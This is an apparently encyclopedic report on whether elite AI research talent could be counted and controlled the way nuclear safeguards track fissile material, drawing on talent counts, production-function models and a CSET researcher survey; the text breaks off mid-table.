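# AI research talent as a possible control point before 2023

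## Background: the search for something in AI that could be controlled

In debates about AI policy, "talent" means the people who can do AI research or advanced engineering. In the 2010s and early 2020s, many analysts thought that progress in AI depended on a small number of these people. Some asked whether governments could steer the technology by controlling where they lived and whom they worked for, much as governments try to limit the spread of nuclear weapons by monitoring the material used to make them.

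In this report, a control point is an input that a technology cannot do without and that an authority can find, count and withhold. Tanks need steel, but steel is not a control point, because so much of it moves through the ordinary economy that no inspector would notice a few tanks' worth going missing. The standard example of a control point is the fissile material in a nuclear bomb.

### Why fissile material works as a control point

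A nuclear weapon needs fissile material, certain isotopes of uranium or plutonium, to sustain its explosive chain reaction (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, *Fact Sheet* on plutonium, 2021). Isotopes are versions of an element whose atoms differ in mass. Neither material occurs naturally in usable form. Natural uranium contains only about 0.7% uranium-235, the fissile isotope, and nearly all the rest is uranium-238. The two are chemically almost identical and differ in mass by little more than one per cent, so an enrichment plant has to repeat a very slight physical separation many times in long chains of machines.

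Plutonium occurs in nature only in traces. To get it in quantity, a state must irradiate uranium in a reactor and then extract the plutonium from the spent fuel, as the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fissile Materials Basics* describes. The extraction, called reprocessing, requires heavy shielding because spent fuel is so radioactive. Whether it uses enriched uranium or plutonium, a state that wants a bomb needs industrial facilities that are hard, but not impossible, to hide.

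The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sends inspectors to check that states do not divert civilian nuclear material into weapons, and its methods resemble an auditor's. The operator of a plant divides it into areas, measures whatever enters or leaves each one, and periodically takes stock of what is there. The sum is simple:

material unaccounted for = (opening stock + receipts − shipments) − closing stock

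Suppose an area starts the year with 500 kg of nuclear material, takes in 200 kg and ships out 180 kg. It should then hold 520 kg, so if the stocktaking finds 518 kg, 2 kg is unaccounted for. Some gap is normal because measurements are imprecise and material sticks inside pipes and filters. Inspectors therefore compare the gap with the expected measurement error and worry when error cannot explain it. Seals and surveillance equipment provide a further check. The IAEA also plans for cheating, and its safeguards glossary lists methods such as falsifying records, using dummy fuel assemblies and borrowing material from another site during an inspection.

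Nuclear inspectors use the "significant quantity" to decide how small a loss of material they need to catch. It is roughly the amount from which someone might be able to make one nuclear explosive. The IAEA uses it alongside an estimate of how long a state would need to turn each material into finished metal parts for a bomb.

| Material | Significant quantity | Time to turn it into bomb parts |
|---|---|---|
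| Plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days from metal; 1–3 months from spent fuel |
| Highly enriched uranium (20% or more uranium-235) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days from metal; 1–3 weeks from oxide |
| Uranium below 20% | 75 kg of uranium-235, or 10 tonnes of natural uranium | 3–12 months |

The 25 kg refers only to the uranium-235 in the metal, so at 20% enrichment a significant quantity weighs 125 kg. These figures allow for losses in manufacture, so they are not critical masses, the smallest amounts that can sustain a chain reaction. Critics think the figures are far too high. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* restates a proposal from the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, to cut the values for plutonium and highly enriched uranium by a factor of about eight, which would bring plutonium down to roughly 1 kg. That would make the inspectors'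 job harder, but both sides assume that inspectors can weigh the material.

Building nuclear weapons also takes skilled people. Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* lists some of what a would-be nuclear state needs: enriched uranium or plutonium, physicists, chemists, computing power, processing plants, specialists in materials and electronics, money, institutions that can manage a huge construction project, and somewhere to test. Safeguards nevertheless concentrate on the uranium and plutonium and take the know-how for granted. The conversion times above assume that the state already has its factories, has rehearsed the process, and has built and tested every non-nuclear component.

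### What goes into AI

AI has no obvious counterpart to plutonium, so anyone looking for a control point has to start from a list of inputs. The research agenda *AI Governance* (Dafoe, 2018) named five plausibly key inputs: compute, talent, data, insight and money.

Compute is the computing power that developers use to train and run AI systems, and by extension the chips that supply it. Dafoe cited an estimate that the compute behind leading systems had been doubling every three and a half months. Data are the examples from which a system learns, and he noted that one large new dataset had sometimes suddenly improved what systems could do at a particular task. Insight covers new ideas about how to build systems. A new idea can take little effort to apply; for example, a relatively simple change to an algorithm had brought massive improvements at Atari video games. Talent is the people who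 do the research, and money is the funding for the other four. The five overlap a good deal, since developers spend money on compute and talent, and insight comes largely from talented people.

Whether any of them could serve as a control point depends on how they combine, a relationship that Dafoe called the "AI production function". In a footnote he wrote down one simple possibility:

f(X, Y, Z) = min(X, Y, Z)

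Suppose progress in AI equals the scarcest of three inputs, X, Y and Z. If X = 0 and Y = Z = 1, there is no progress, and raising X to 1 raises progress to 1. An authority could then hold back progress by withholding any one essential input. If the inputs instead add up, as in X + Y + Z, a developer who is short of one can compensate with more of another, and withholding a single input mostly raises the developer's costs. Dafoe left open which model fits AI, and asked where the bottlenecks were likely to be and how quickly a newcomer could enter the field by spending money.

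He listed talent as something to measure and model, not as something to restrict. When he asked how a state might close off AI research or assets, he gave compute as his example of an asset. The broader idea of governing AI through its inputs lasted, and *Advanced AI Governance*, a later literature review, includes "governance regimes on AI inputs" among the field's policy proposals.

### Why talent looked promising

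In January 2014 Google reportedly paid more than $400 million for DeepMind, a London company with about 50 staff and no product on the market. MIT Technology Review's *Is Google Cornering the Market on Deep Learning?* (2014) described the purchase as a way to acquire people. Yoshua Bengio, a professor at the University of Montreal, estimated that the world had only about 50 experts in deep learning (the method behind most recent progress in AI), many of them still graduate students, and that about a dozen worked at DeepMind. On those figures, Google paid over $30 million per expert. Before the deal, Peter Norvig, a research director at Google, had estimated that the company employed "less than 50 percent but certainly more than 5 percent" of the leading experts in machine learning, the wider field. The article counted Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun as the three originators of deep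 learning. Hinton had already gone to Google part-time and LeCun to Facebook, so only Bengio still worked solely at a university.

By 2017 the market for AI talent was larger and no less competitive. According to the New York Times' *Tech companies go for broke on AI talent*, published that October, typical AI specialists could earn $300,000 to $500,000 a year or more in salary and stock, including some with only a few years' experience. DeepMind spent $138 million on its 400 employees in 2016, an average of $345,000 each, including staff who weren't researchers. Six of the University of Washington's 20 AI professors were on full or partial leave to work elsewhere. Pay was high even at OpenAI, then a non-profit laboratory. According to MIT Technology Review's *AI experts' salaries are topping $1 million*, OpenAI paid one researcher more than $1.9 million in 2016, and pay and benefits made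 up over $7 million of the $11 million it spent in its first year.

This looked encouraging to someone with the nuclear comparison in mind. The experts were few, employers were plainly willing to pay them enormous sums, and many of them worked in a handful of laboratories with publicly known locations. But estimates of their number were uncertain. Element AI, a Montreal laboratory that employed such people, told the New York Times that fewer than 10,000 people in the world could tackle serious AI research. That is 200 times Bengio's figure, partly because the field had grown and partly because the two estimates described different groups. High pay is evidence of a shortage at the time of hiring, but little evidence of how long the shortage will last. The New York Times article also described companies teaching deep learning to their existing engineers, and stand-alone online courses for everyone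 else.

How far such courses could close the gap depends on what kind of knowledge an expert has. Tacit knowledge is skill that people learn by practice and by working alongside experts, and find hard to write down. Delaney (1998), in *Knowledge, tacit*, traces the term to the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who held that "we know much more than we can tell". Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* gives a sharper definition from Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, who have studied how weapons designers learn their trade. On their account, explicit knowledge is whatever people can put into words or symbols and therefore store, copy and send by impersonal means, such as a document or a computer file. Tacit knowledge is what nobody has put into that form, and perhaps nobody can. It is easy to underrate. MacKenzie and Spinardi write in The Independent that the physicists of the Manhattan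 Project expected designing the bomb to be the easy part. In machine learning, tacit knowledge might include a feel for why a training run is failing, or for which of many settings to change first.

If the skill that matters is tacit, a government can control it by controlling the people who have it. Stopping them at the airport achieves little if the skill is explicit, because it can go abroad in a paper or a file of code. AI research in the 2010s involved plenty of both kinds of skill. The New York Times reported that the basic concepts of deep learning needed little more than high-school mathematics, but that real expertise took harder mathematics and an intuition that some practitioners called "a dark art". Bengio pointed out that training a PhD takes many years. But Dafoe observed that researchers did basic AI work largely in the open and had strong reasons to publish it.

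### National advantage and international control

A government might want influence over talent for two quite different purposes, and writing on the subject often runs them together.

Talent can give a country a national advantage if it has more or better researchers than its rivals. Canada, for example, had a national AI strategy and two DeepMind offices. Dafoe asked whether a country in that position could keep the returns on its investment, or whether talent "inevitably gravitates" towards established leaders such as Silicon Valley. He placed the question under "AI nationalism", the tendency of states to spend heavily on keeping and building up their own AI capabilities.

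The other purpose is international control, in which several states accept limits on a technology and can check that the others are keeping to them. A hypothetical example for talent would be an agreement between the United States and China to cap the number of researchers working on the most powerful systems, with inspectors free to examine laboratories' staff lists. Dafoe discussed several models for international AI bodies but described none of them in terms of people. They ranged from an agency that only sets safety standards, through an inspectorate like the IAEA and a body strong enough to enforce the rules itself, to an "Atomic Development Authority" that would itself hold the dangerous materials.

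A policy can look good for one purpose and useless or harmful for the other. When an American laboratory hires a researcher away from Beijing, the United States gains on China, but the number of AI researchers in the world stays the same. A programme to train thousands of new PhDs may strengthen the country that pays for it, but it also gives any future inspectorate thousands more people to track.

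Dafoe raised the possibility that a close race between AI developers is more dangerous than one with a clear leader, because closely matched competitors will skimp on caution. If so, he wrote, it would arguably be better for the leaders to stop their capabilities from spreading. Someone who accepts this argument can favour national advantage for the sake of everybody's safety. This would still not amount to international control, since the countries left behind could not check what the leader was doing.

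Dafoe conjectured that states are more likely to cooperate when they can verify compliance easily, publicly and quickly, and when "breakout time", the time a state needs to profit from breaking the agreement, is long. For nuclear inspectors monitoring natural uranium, that time is between three and twelve months. Dafoe thought that AI in general looked less favourable than other technologies on both counts, though he hoped that technical ingenuity might improve this.

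### CSET and the Centre for the Governance of AI

Much of the research on AI talent came from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank that opened at Georgetown University in Washington in early 2019. CSET's stated purpose is to give policymakers analysis of emerging technologies and their implications for national and international security. Its first director was Jason Matheny, who had run the research agency of the US intelligence community. In Georgetown University's *Q&A With Jason Matheny*, he described a stream of work on talent and flows of knowledge, focused on how to design trade and workforce policies "for global competitions in AI". His wording emphasized national advantage, although another stream dealt with how competing nations could avoid accidents and miscalculation.

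CSET's main funder had its own reservations about competition. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, provided $55 million over five years to start the centre. Its *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* (2019) complained that national security circles were often too focused on technological superiority, and warned that pursuing it single-mindedly could make some of the worst risks from AI much worse. Open Philanthropy hoped that well-informed officials would take accidents and arms races more seriously. CSET's studies of who trains, hires and keeps AI researchers therefore came from an institution with broader aims than keeping the United States ahead, even where the studies themselves ask how to do that.

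The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) was closer to the question of international control. Dafoe founded it in 2018 within the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research group, as the successor to smaller groups started at Yale in 2016 and Oxford in 2017. It became an independent non-profit in 2021. GovAI says its research focuses on threats that general-purpose AI systems may pose to security. The main questions it lists today include international governance and "compute governance" (how decisions about access to computing power affect outcomes), but talent is not listed separately.

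## How the elite researchers were counted

The early figures for AI talent, such as Bengio's 50 deep learning experts and Element AI's 10,000 researchers, were rough estimates that people in the field gave to journalists. From 2017, companies, universities and think tanks tried to count more carefully. Their totals for the late 2010s still ranged from fewer than 1,000 people to about 300,000, mostly because they were counting different groups.

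### How a count works

Nearly all the counts follow the same steps. An analyst chooses a visible marker of skill, such as a doctorate, a conference paper or a job title on LinkedIn. The analyst then finds people with that marker, usually takes a sample of them, looks up their careers, assigns each person to a country, and scales the result up to the whole group.

The marker used to identify researchers determines who can be counted. Counting doctorates leaves out engineers who learned machine learning on the job, and counting conference papers leaves out people who do research without publishing it, a group that can grow quickly. From June 2019 to June 2020, five companies increased their research staff with machine-learning skills by 27%, but the industry's publications did not increase, the RAND Forecasting Initiative found in *The U.S. AI Industry's Demand for AI-Skilled Researchers Is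 Increasing*. LinkedIn profiles include some of these people, but members report their own skills, and LinkedIn covered less than 40% of the workforce in China and India, according to the AI Index's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2021*.

MacroPolo, a think tank run by the Paulson Institute in Chicago, published unusually full notes on the later steps. *Chinese AI Talent in Six Charts* (2019) estimated the number of Chinese-born researchers among 3,824 authors at the 2018 Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), one of the main annual meetings in machine learning. MacroPolo picked out the 1,087 authors with Chinese surnames, drew 69 of them at random, and researched where each had studied and worked. The sample implied that about 88% of the 1,087 were Chinese-born, or 955 people, a quarter of all the authors.

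MacroPolo gave a margin of error of 7.8 percentage points. If we apply it to the 88%, the true number could be between about 870 and 1,040, or 23% to 27% of the authors. This is precise enough for a national share, but the margins are wider for smaller groups. For example, MacroPolo reported that 78% of the Chinese-born authors who had gone to graduate school in the United States now worked at American institutions. That figure comes from 14 people, 11 of whom had stayed, and has a margin of error of 22 points.

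Public records rarely give a researcher's citizenship, so analysts use the country of the first degree instead. Sheehan and Zhuang, in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (2025), call this "a rough proxy". In its 2019 study, MacroPolo used the location of a researcher's high school when it could find it. When it could not, it counted someone who left China at 18 for an American university as American. It also dropped some authors at Chinese institutions because it could not determine where they had earned their first degrees.

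MacroPolo assigned each employer to the country of its headquarters, so a researcher at Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing counted as working for an American institution. Kaiming He worked there when he and his colleagues wrote their paper on ResNet, a way of building very deep neural networks. According to a November 2026 article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Phoenix), the journal Nature found the paper to be the most cited study of this century. Under the headquarters rule, it counts as American work. That may be reasonable for someone studying which countries' companies benefit from research, but a government that wants to restrict a researcher's movements needs to know which country the researcher is in.

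### Element AI and Tencent

Element AI published a fuller count in 2018. It searched LinkedIn for people with doctorates and AI skills and found about 22,000. The company conceded that its sources leaned towards the West and the English language, and that it might have missed experts in China and Japan. IndustryWeek's *Just How Shallow is the Artificial Intelligence Talent Pool?* pointed out that Element AI also had a commercial reason to make talent look rare, since it sold AI services to companies that might otherwise hire their own experts. Its chief executive, Jean-François Gagné, said the aim of the count was to show how bad the shortage was.

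In its second report, in 2019, Element AI estimated that 36,524 people worldwide identified themselves online as AI specialists, up from 22,064 a year earlier. Universities cannot train people that fast, so many of the newcomers had presumably moved from neighbouring fields or rewritten their profiles. Element AI also counted 22,400 people who had published at least one paper in 2018 at any of 21 leading AI conferences. VentureBeat (2019) reported that this group had grown by 19% in a year, a much slower rate.

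The two methods also gave different results for China. It ranked second to the United States by conference authors, but Element AI found its self-identified specialists concentrated in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, France and Germany. China was probably missing from that list because Chinese specialists were not on LinkedIn. For its third report, in 2020, Element AI broadened its methods again to include the main technical jobs in the AI industry.

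In 2017, the research institute of Tencent, the Chinese internet company, made a far larger estimate. It put the world's AI talent at about 300,000 people and industry's needs in the millions, according to the South China Morning Post's *China's AI dreams stymied by shortage of talent*. About 200,000 of the 300,000 already worked in various industries, and the other 100,000 were students. Tencent gave little detail on how it reached these figures, and a news report quoted on Slashdot, a technology site, called them "unavoidably speculative".

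Tencent's report counted 300,000 people, including students who had yet to start work, but estimated that fewer than 1,000 people were capable of steering the field. People could therefore cite it to argue either that AI talent was extremely scarce or that there was too much of it to control. Element AI's count of 22,000 was limited to people with doctorates and an online profile, so all three figures could be roughly right.

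### Three definitions of the same year

The effect of a definition is easiest to see within a single year. Suppose the United States and China had agreed in 2018 to register every elite researcher and had to decide who qualified.

| Definition | People worldwide | Chinese researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Authors of papers chosen for a talk at NeurIPS | 113 | 10 Chinese-born (9%), all at American institutions or about to join one |
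| Authors of other papers accepted at NeurIPS | 3,824 | 955 Chinese-born (25%), about 315 of them at Chinese institutions |
| Authors at any of 21 leading conferences | 22,400 | 2,525 in China (11%), against 10,295 in the United States (46%) |

The first two rows use MacroPolo's figures. The third uses Element AI's, with national numbers as reported by Analytics India Magazine, and its group is about 200 times the size of the first. Under the strictest definition, China would have had almost nobody to register, and the agreement would in effect have been the United States regulating its own laboratories. Under the loosest, China would have had to register some 2,500 people and the United States four times as many.

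A count from Tsinghua University in Beijing showed a similar pattern. Axios (2018) reported that the United States had nearly 14% of the world's AI talent and China just under 9%, but that among the very best, China had only about a fifth as many people as the United States. So a strict threshold in 2018 made talent look scarce and concentrated in the United States. It also produced an unstable list, because NeurIPS chooses a new set of talks every year, and researchers could drop off when their next paper got a poster instead, even though they still had the relevant skills.

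The choice of threshold still affected the comparison four years later, when China had gained a great deal of ground. MIT Technology Review (2024), citing MacroPolo's data, reported that among the top 2% of NeurIPS authors in 2022, 28% were American and 26% Chinese. Among the top 20%, researchers with first degrees from China outnumbered those with first degrees from the United States by more than two to one.

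### The Global AI Talent Tracker and its successors

MacroPolo thought that earlier counts covered only a single moment and ignored differences in quality. Its Global AI Talent Tracker, introduced in *America's Got AI Talent* (2020), sampled 675 authors from NeurIPS 2019. The conference had accepted 1,428 of 6,615 papers, or 21.6%, and MacroPolo described the authors as approximately the top 20% of AI researchers. However, 21.6% is a share of submitted papers, not of researchers. People who submit several papers have more chances of acceptance, and the figure leaves out researchers who never submit.

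The sample of 675 people was large enough to compare big countries, but not for much else. China Banking News reported that 3% of them earned their first degrees in Iran, which would be about 20 people. MacroPolo warned that its regional samples could be quite small.

MacroPolo repeated the count for NeurIPS 2022 in *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) and closed in 2025. In September 2026, Damien Ma and Binyi Yang continued the series with the Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, which covers NeurIPS 2025.

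| NeurIPS conference | Papers accepted | Working in US | Working in China | First degree in US | First degree in China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 1,428 | 59% | 11% | 20% | 29% |
| 2022 | 2,671 | 42% | 28% | 18% | 47% |
| 2025 | 5,823 | 34% | 41% | 13% | 57% |

The workplace figures for 2019 and 2022 come from Sheehan and Zhuang, and the American share of first degrees in 2022 comes from OODA Loop, a technology news site. Ma and Yang give slightly different workplace figures for 2022, with 46% in the United States and 27% in China. The numbers are therefore approximate, but the four-point discrepancy is small compared with the change since 2019. American institutions had more than five times as many of these researchers as Chinese institutions in 2019, but fewer than Chinese institutions by 2025.

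The total has changed even more than the shares. NeurIPS 2018 had fewer than 4,000 authors, and NeurIPS 2025 had 25,677. The conference accepts a fairly steady fraction of submissions, between a fifth and a quarter, so the number of "elite" researchers rises whenever more people submit papers. If Carnegie's percentages hold for all the authors, about 8,700 worked in the United States in 2025. That is more than twice the worldwide total in 2018 by the same measure, even though America's share fell over that period.

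Carnegie's method also differs from MacroPolo's. Ma and Yang traced more than 10,000 authors, about 40% of the total, instead of drawing a small random sample. They used AI tools to process the career histories that researchers enter themselves on OpenReview, the conference's submission website, and people checked the results (Stan, 2026, *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds*). Authors who fill in their profiles completely may differ from those who don't.

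The Economist made a separate count of the same conference in March 2026, which is a helpful check. It drew 600 papers at random, with almost 4,000 authors, and found that 37% worked for Chinese organisations and 32% for American ones. Half had first degrees from China, compared with 57% in Carnegie's count. Both counts put China ahead, and some disagreement between them is to be expected because co-authors often work in the same place, which makes 4,000 people from 600 papers a less informative sample than 4,000 people drawn individually.

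The size of China's lead depends on how researchers are counted. Digital Science, a data company, counts 51,000 active AI researchers in China and 14,000 in the United States, 凤凰网 (Phoenix) reported. That is more than three to one, compared with roughly six to five in Carnegie's count. Broader definitions give much larger totals. CBRE, a property company that tracks where technology workers live, put the AI-skilled workforce of the United States and Canada at 751,000 in June 2026. CBRE based this figure on what people wrote on their LinkedIn profiles, as The State of AI pointed out.

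The Economist also gave reasons to doubt that NeurIPS represents the field. Chinese scientists often need papers at top conferences to win promotion, and Chinese companies tend to release their models openly, which may encourage their staff to publish. Leading American researchers increasingly work in laboratories that keep their results secret. About 35% of NeurIPS authors at American institutions had a first degree from a Chinese institution, while only 15% of 483 contributors to OpenAI's GPT-5 had any degree from one. The GPT-5 group includes marketing and design staff, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but the difference is large enough to suggest that a conference is a poor guide to who works at a leading company.

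### What an inspector would need to know

An authority that wanted to control talent would have to identify nearly all the researchers and know where they were and what they were working on. Labour-market counts were not designed to meet this standard.

Missing people barely distort a national percentage if they resemble the people in the sample, so Carnegie could leave some 15,000 authors untraced and still estimate China's share reasonably well. A control regime would need a much fuller count. A nuclear plant that could account for only 40% of its plutonium would cause an international incident. The people missing from a control regime's count would also probably not be typical, because a government with a secret project would want to hide its researchers and could do so by telling them not to publish. Conference data would then appear to show the country losing talent when its researchers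 had only stopped submitting papers.

LinkedIn data would be no better. *Technical Tiers* (2025), by the think tank Interface, used a sample of 1.6 million people in 31 countries and separated deep learning specialists from software developers and non-technical staff, as an inspectorate would want to. But when Interface studied migration using data on a similar number of people, it lacked data on China's domestic workforce and had to leave it out, which a treaty between the United States and China could hardly do.

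It is harder still to establish what researchers are working on now. A conference paper lists names, which many workforce statistics do not, but it describes research that its authors have already finished. Another option is to ask researchers directly. *Skilled and Mobile* (Zwetsloot, Kahn and colleagues, 2021) reports a 2019 survey that asked AI researchers where they wanted to live. The survey team contacted 3,030 authors from NeurIPS and a similar conference, and 524 replied, of whom only 21 were known to live in China. Academics ran the survey, and answering was voluntary. An inspectorate could demand answers, but it would first need a list of researchers to ask.

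Employers' records would help more than any of these sources. CSET's *Identifying the AI Development Workforce* defines the relevant jobs as those that need specialised knowledge and contribute directly to the technical development of AI systems. With that definition and a laboratory's staff list, an inspector could begin to separate the researchers from other staff. The inspector would still have to trust the laboratory's job descriptions, and would learn nothing about undeclared laboratories.

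## Whether talent was the bottleneck

Before 2023, analysts disagreed about whether the bottleneck in AI was people or compute. A bottleneck is the input whose shortage limits output even when the other inputs are plentiful. If AI progress depended mainly on something other than talent, a government would gain little by withholding elite researchers, even if it could identify them all.

Those who saw talent as the bottleneck argued that chips and data are useless without people who know what to do with them. A rich company could order more chips, but it couldn't as readily obtain more researchers of Geoffrey Hinton's ability. Others saw compute as the bottleneck because researchers published most of their methods, which gave the advantage to whoever could run them at the largest scale. *Compute is a Strategic Resource*, published by the Washington think tank IAPS, compares compute to oil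 and steel capacity because it is scarce, concentrated and controllable. It concedes that this view may be controversial, since others consider compute one of many inputs, about as important as talent or data.

### How far compute can replace people

How far compute can replace people depends on the production function, the rule that gives the amount of output for any combination of inputs. A standard formula covers Dafoe's minimum, in which the scarcest input sets the pace, as well as inputs that simply add up and everything in between:

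Y = [aT^r + (1 − a)C^r]^(1/r)

Y is progress, T is talent and C is compute. The weight given to talent is a, which lies between 0 and 1, and r determines how easily one input can replace the other. At r = 1 the formula is a weighted sum, and a laboratory can swap people for chips at a fixed rate. Replacement gets harder as r falls. As r approaches 0 the formula becomes T^a × C^(1−a), and as r approaches minus infinity it becomes Dafoe's minimum.

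Suppose a = 0.5 and both inputs start at 1, so that progress is also 1. If compute then rises tenfold and r = −1, the bracket equals 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55, and progress is 1/0.55, or about 1.8. As r approaches 0, progress approaches the square root of 10, or about 3.2.

| Change | Progress if r = −1 | Progress in the limit r = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times the compute, same talent | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| Half the talent, same compute | 0.67 | 0.71 |
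| Half the talent, ten times the compute | 0.95 | 2.2 |

These numbers are illustrative, not estimates of the real AI industry. Halving a rival's talent reduces its progress by about 30% in both columns, so very little can be inferred about r from the immediate damage. Someone who wanted to withhold talent would need to find out whether the rival could recover by adding compute, which depends on r. In the limit r = 0, the rival can make up the whole loss by doubling its compute. At r = −1, no amount of compute is enough, and even a tenfold increase leaves it slightly worse off than before.

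If a country's compute had grown at the estimated rate Dafoe cited for leading systems, and r had been close to 0, a single doubling, or about three and a half months of growth, would have made up for losing half its researchers. CSET thought this pace unsustainable because of cost, hardware supply and engineering difficulties. Slower growth would make talent denial more effective, but denial would still only delay the country, not limit it permanently.

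The formula also treats talent as a uniform quantity, like electricity, but researchers differ in ability. A country that lost half of its researchers could lose much more or much less than half of its talent, depending on who left.

### What high salaries can prove

The very high salaries that employers paid AI experts in the 2010s do not prove that talent was the bottleneck, though many people thought they did. Pay reflects what one more researcher adds, given the chips the employer already has. In the example above, a tenfold increase in compute roughly triples what an extra researcher adds, whether r is −1 or 0. Salaries could therefore rise sharply because compute was driving progress and employers needed people to direct it.

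The market in 2025 fits this reading. In June, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. A researcher who makes training 1% more efficient on a $10 billion computing cluster saves that much, while few people could be worth it for the code they write by hand.

The shortage was also narrower than talk of an "AI skills gap" suggested. Tech Brew (2021) reported that CSET found little evidence of a massive, urgent gap. If there was a shortage, it was probably confined to highly specialised roles such as research scientist. Universities and other sources of new staff were working to meet the demand for software developers and data scientists, and CSET found no gap in less technical jobs such as project management. A narrow shortage makes talent more practical as a control point, since there are fewer people to watch.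 But most of the large headcounts from the late 2010s are poor measures of that shortage, because they included ordinary technical staff, who were never especially scarce.

### Where people fit in lists of inputs

How analysts classified talent when comparing countries affected whether it looked like the bottleneck. In *Deciphering China's AI Dream*, Ding (2018) compared China with the United States on four "drivers" of AI: hardware, data, research and algorithms, and the commercial AI sector. Ding counted talent under research and algorithms, combining each country's number of AI experts with its share of presentations at a leading conference. China had 39,200 experts and the United States 78,700. These figures came from Tencent's count of 300,000 people worldwide, so they included many who were far from elite.

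Ding thought a talent shortage might partly explain why China lagged in fundamental research, as opposed to applications of existing methods. Nearly half of AI researchers in the United States had worked for more than ten years, compared with a quarter in China. Pay was not an obvious obstacle, because AI scientists in China earned between 70% and 150% of the American average.

Ding then averaged the four drivers into an index of each country's share of the world's AI potential. China scored 17 and the United States 33. China led only on data, which would have needed more than four times the weight of each other driver for the two countries to tie. Ding called the index a first cut and said its proxies were imperfect.

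An average assumes that strength in one driver can offset weakness in another. If the scarcest input sets the pace instead, each country should be judged by its worst driver. On Ding's measures, China's worst driver was hardware, at about 6% of the world total. The United States' was data, also at about 6%, because Ding used mobile phone users as his proxy and China had over three times as many. The two countries would then tie, although averaging the same figures puts the United States ahead two to one. It is implausible that a shortage of phone users was holding back American AI in 2018, but the example shows how much a ranking can depend on an unstated assumption about whether one input can make up for another. Ding noted that AI experts disagreed widely when asked how sensitive progress was to each input.

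Two years later, Ben Buchanan's *The AI Triad and What It Means for National Security Strategy*, published by CSET, listed compute, algorithms and data but not people. The paper is built around one sentence: "Machine learning systems use computing power to execute algorithms that learn from data." Buchanan's example was GPT-3, OpenAI's text generator. Engineers gathered almost a trillion words, filtered them to about 540 gigabytes, devised an algorithm with around 175 billion learned parameters, and ran it on powerful computers for days.

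People mattered even though the triad doesn't list them, because they developed the algorithms and organised everything else. In ChinaTalk's *AI Compute 101*, the historian Chris Miller asked Lennart Heim, who studies the governance of compute, what goes into better algorithms. Heim answered that "naively you can just say, 'Talent.'" He added that effort also depends on pressure, since programmers with plenty of computing power have less reason to write efficient software.

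Buchanan used the triad to draw attention to compute. CSET's *The U.S. Has AI Competition All Wrong* argued that policymakers already discussed data and algorithms but treated compute as a boring commodity. The triad appeals to people designing controls because a government can ship, count or seize chips. That makes compute easier to control, but it doesn't show how much progress depends on compute.

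### The bitter lesson and the scaling laws

The best-known argument that researchers overrate their own contribution is *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) by Rich Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. Sutton looked back over 70 years of AI and concluded that general methods that make use of computation had beaten methods built on human knowledge, "and by a large margin".

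He gave examples from four fields. In chess, most researchers had tried to build an understanding of the game into their programs, and were dismayed when a program based on massive search beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. The same happened in Go about 20 years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge of words and the human vocal tract in the 1970s, and deep learning later relied even less on such knowledge. Researchers in computer vision once wrote programs to look for edges and cylinders, but later replaced them with neural networks that learn for themselves.

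Sutton thought the same cycle lay behind all these cases. Researchers build their own knowledge into a system, which helps in the short term and is satisfying. Progress then levels off. Meanwhile computation keeps getting cheaper, and a simpler method that can use more of it overtakes theirs. Researchers could in principle pursue both approaches, but he pointed out that working on one leaves less time for the other.

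If Sutton is right, much expertise loses its value as compute grows, and a country denied experts in the structure of language, for example, might have lost very little. But his argument doesn't make researchers dispensable, because researchers developed the two methods he credits, search and learning, and someone had to see which versions would keep improving. The people worth withholding would be those who develop general methods. They are probably only part of the field, and harder to recognise in advance than the field as a whole.

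In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models of many sizes and found that prediction error fell smoothly, following a power law, as model size, data and compute increased. Each tenfold increase in compute cut the error by about a tenth, provided that data and model size kept up. Design details such as the network's depth and width made little difference within a wide range. A developer could therefore predict, before spending the money, roughly how much a larger model would improve without any new ideas.

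That is strong evidence that compute could replace some kinds of ingenuity, at least for language models. But it doesn't show what would happen if the researchers left, because skilled people ran every experiment. Hernandez and Brown, also at OpenAI in 2020, found that better algorithms let developers get the same result with much less compute. Because algorithms were improving while compute was growing, it is hard to say how much either would have achieved alone.

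### What researchers told CSET

In 2022, CSET asked researchers directly what held them back. *The Main Resource is the Human* (2023) reports the results, and its title summarizes the main finding. *Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024) describes the method and results in more detail.

The team collected email addresses for 27,172 authors at American institutions who had published in 20 leading AI journals and conferences between 2016 and 2021. They found another 3,894 people in industry through LinkedIn. Most of the survey took place in June 2022. They received 410 complete responses and 123 partial ones, equivalent to less than 2% of the people on the two lists. Of those who finished, 67% worked in universities and 29% in industry.

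When asked about the project they considered their most significant contribution in the past five years, 90% of respondents said that specialised knowledge, talent or skills had been very or extremely important to its success, compared with 52% for large amounts of compute and 51% for unique data. The wording may account for some of this difference. Hardly anyone would deny that their best work took skill, and a project can depend completely on compute without needing a large amount of it.

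The budget question is more informative because respondents had to choose. Gelles and colleagues asked what they would spend money on first if their current project's budget doubled, and 52% said they would hire researchers, programmers or engineers. About a fifth would buy compute, and a similar share would collect or clean data. Respondents also said they had rejected or abandoned projects more often for lack of researchers or data than for lack of compute. How often they had only revised projects did not differ significantly between lack of researchers and lack of compute. While 76% had at least sometimes revised a project because they didn't have enough compute, 43% had never rejected one for that reason.

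Respondents answered differently when CSET asked about the whole field. It listed five possible causes of AI progress and asked how much they agreed with each.

| Possible cause | Strongly agree, past decade | Strongly agree, next decade |
|---|---|---|
| More compute | 59% | 40% |
| More or better data | 47% | 44% |
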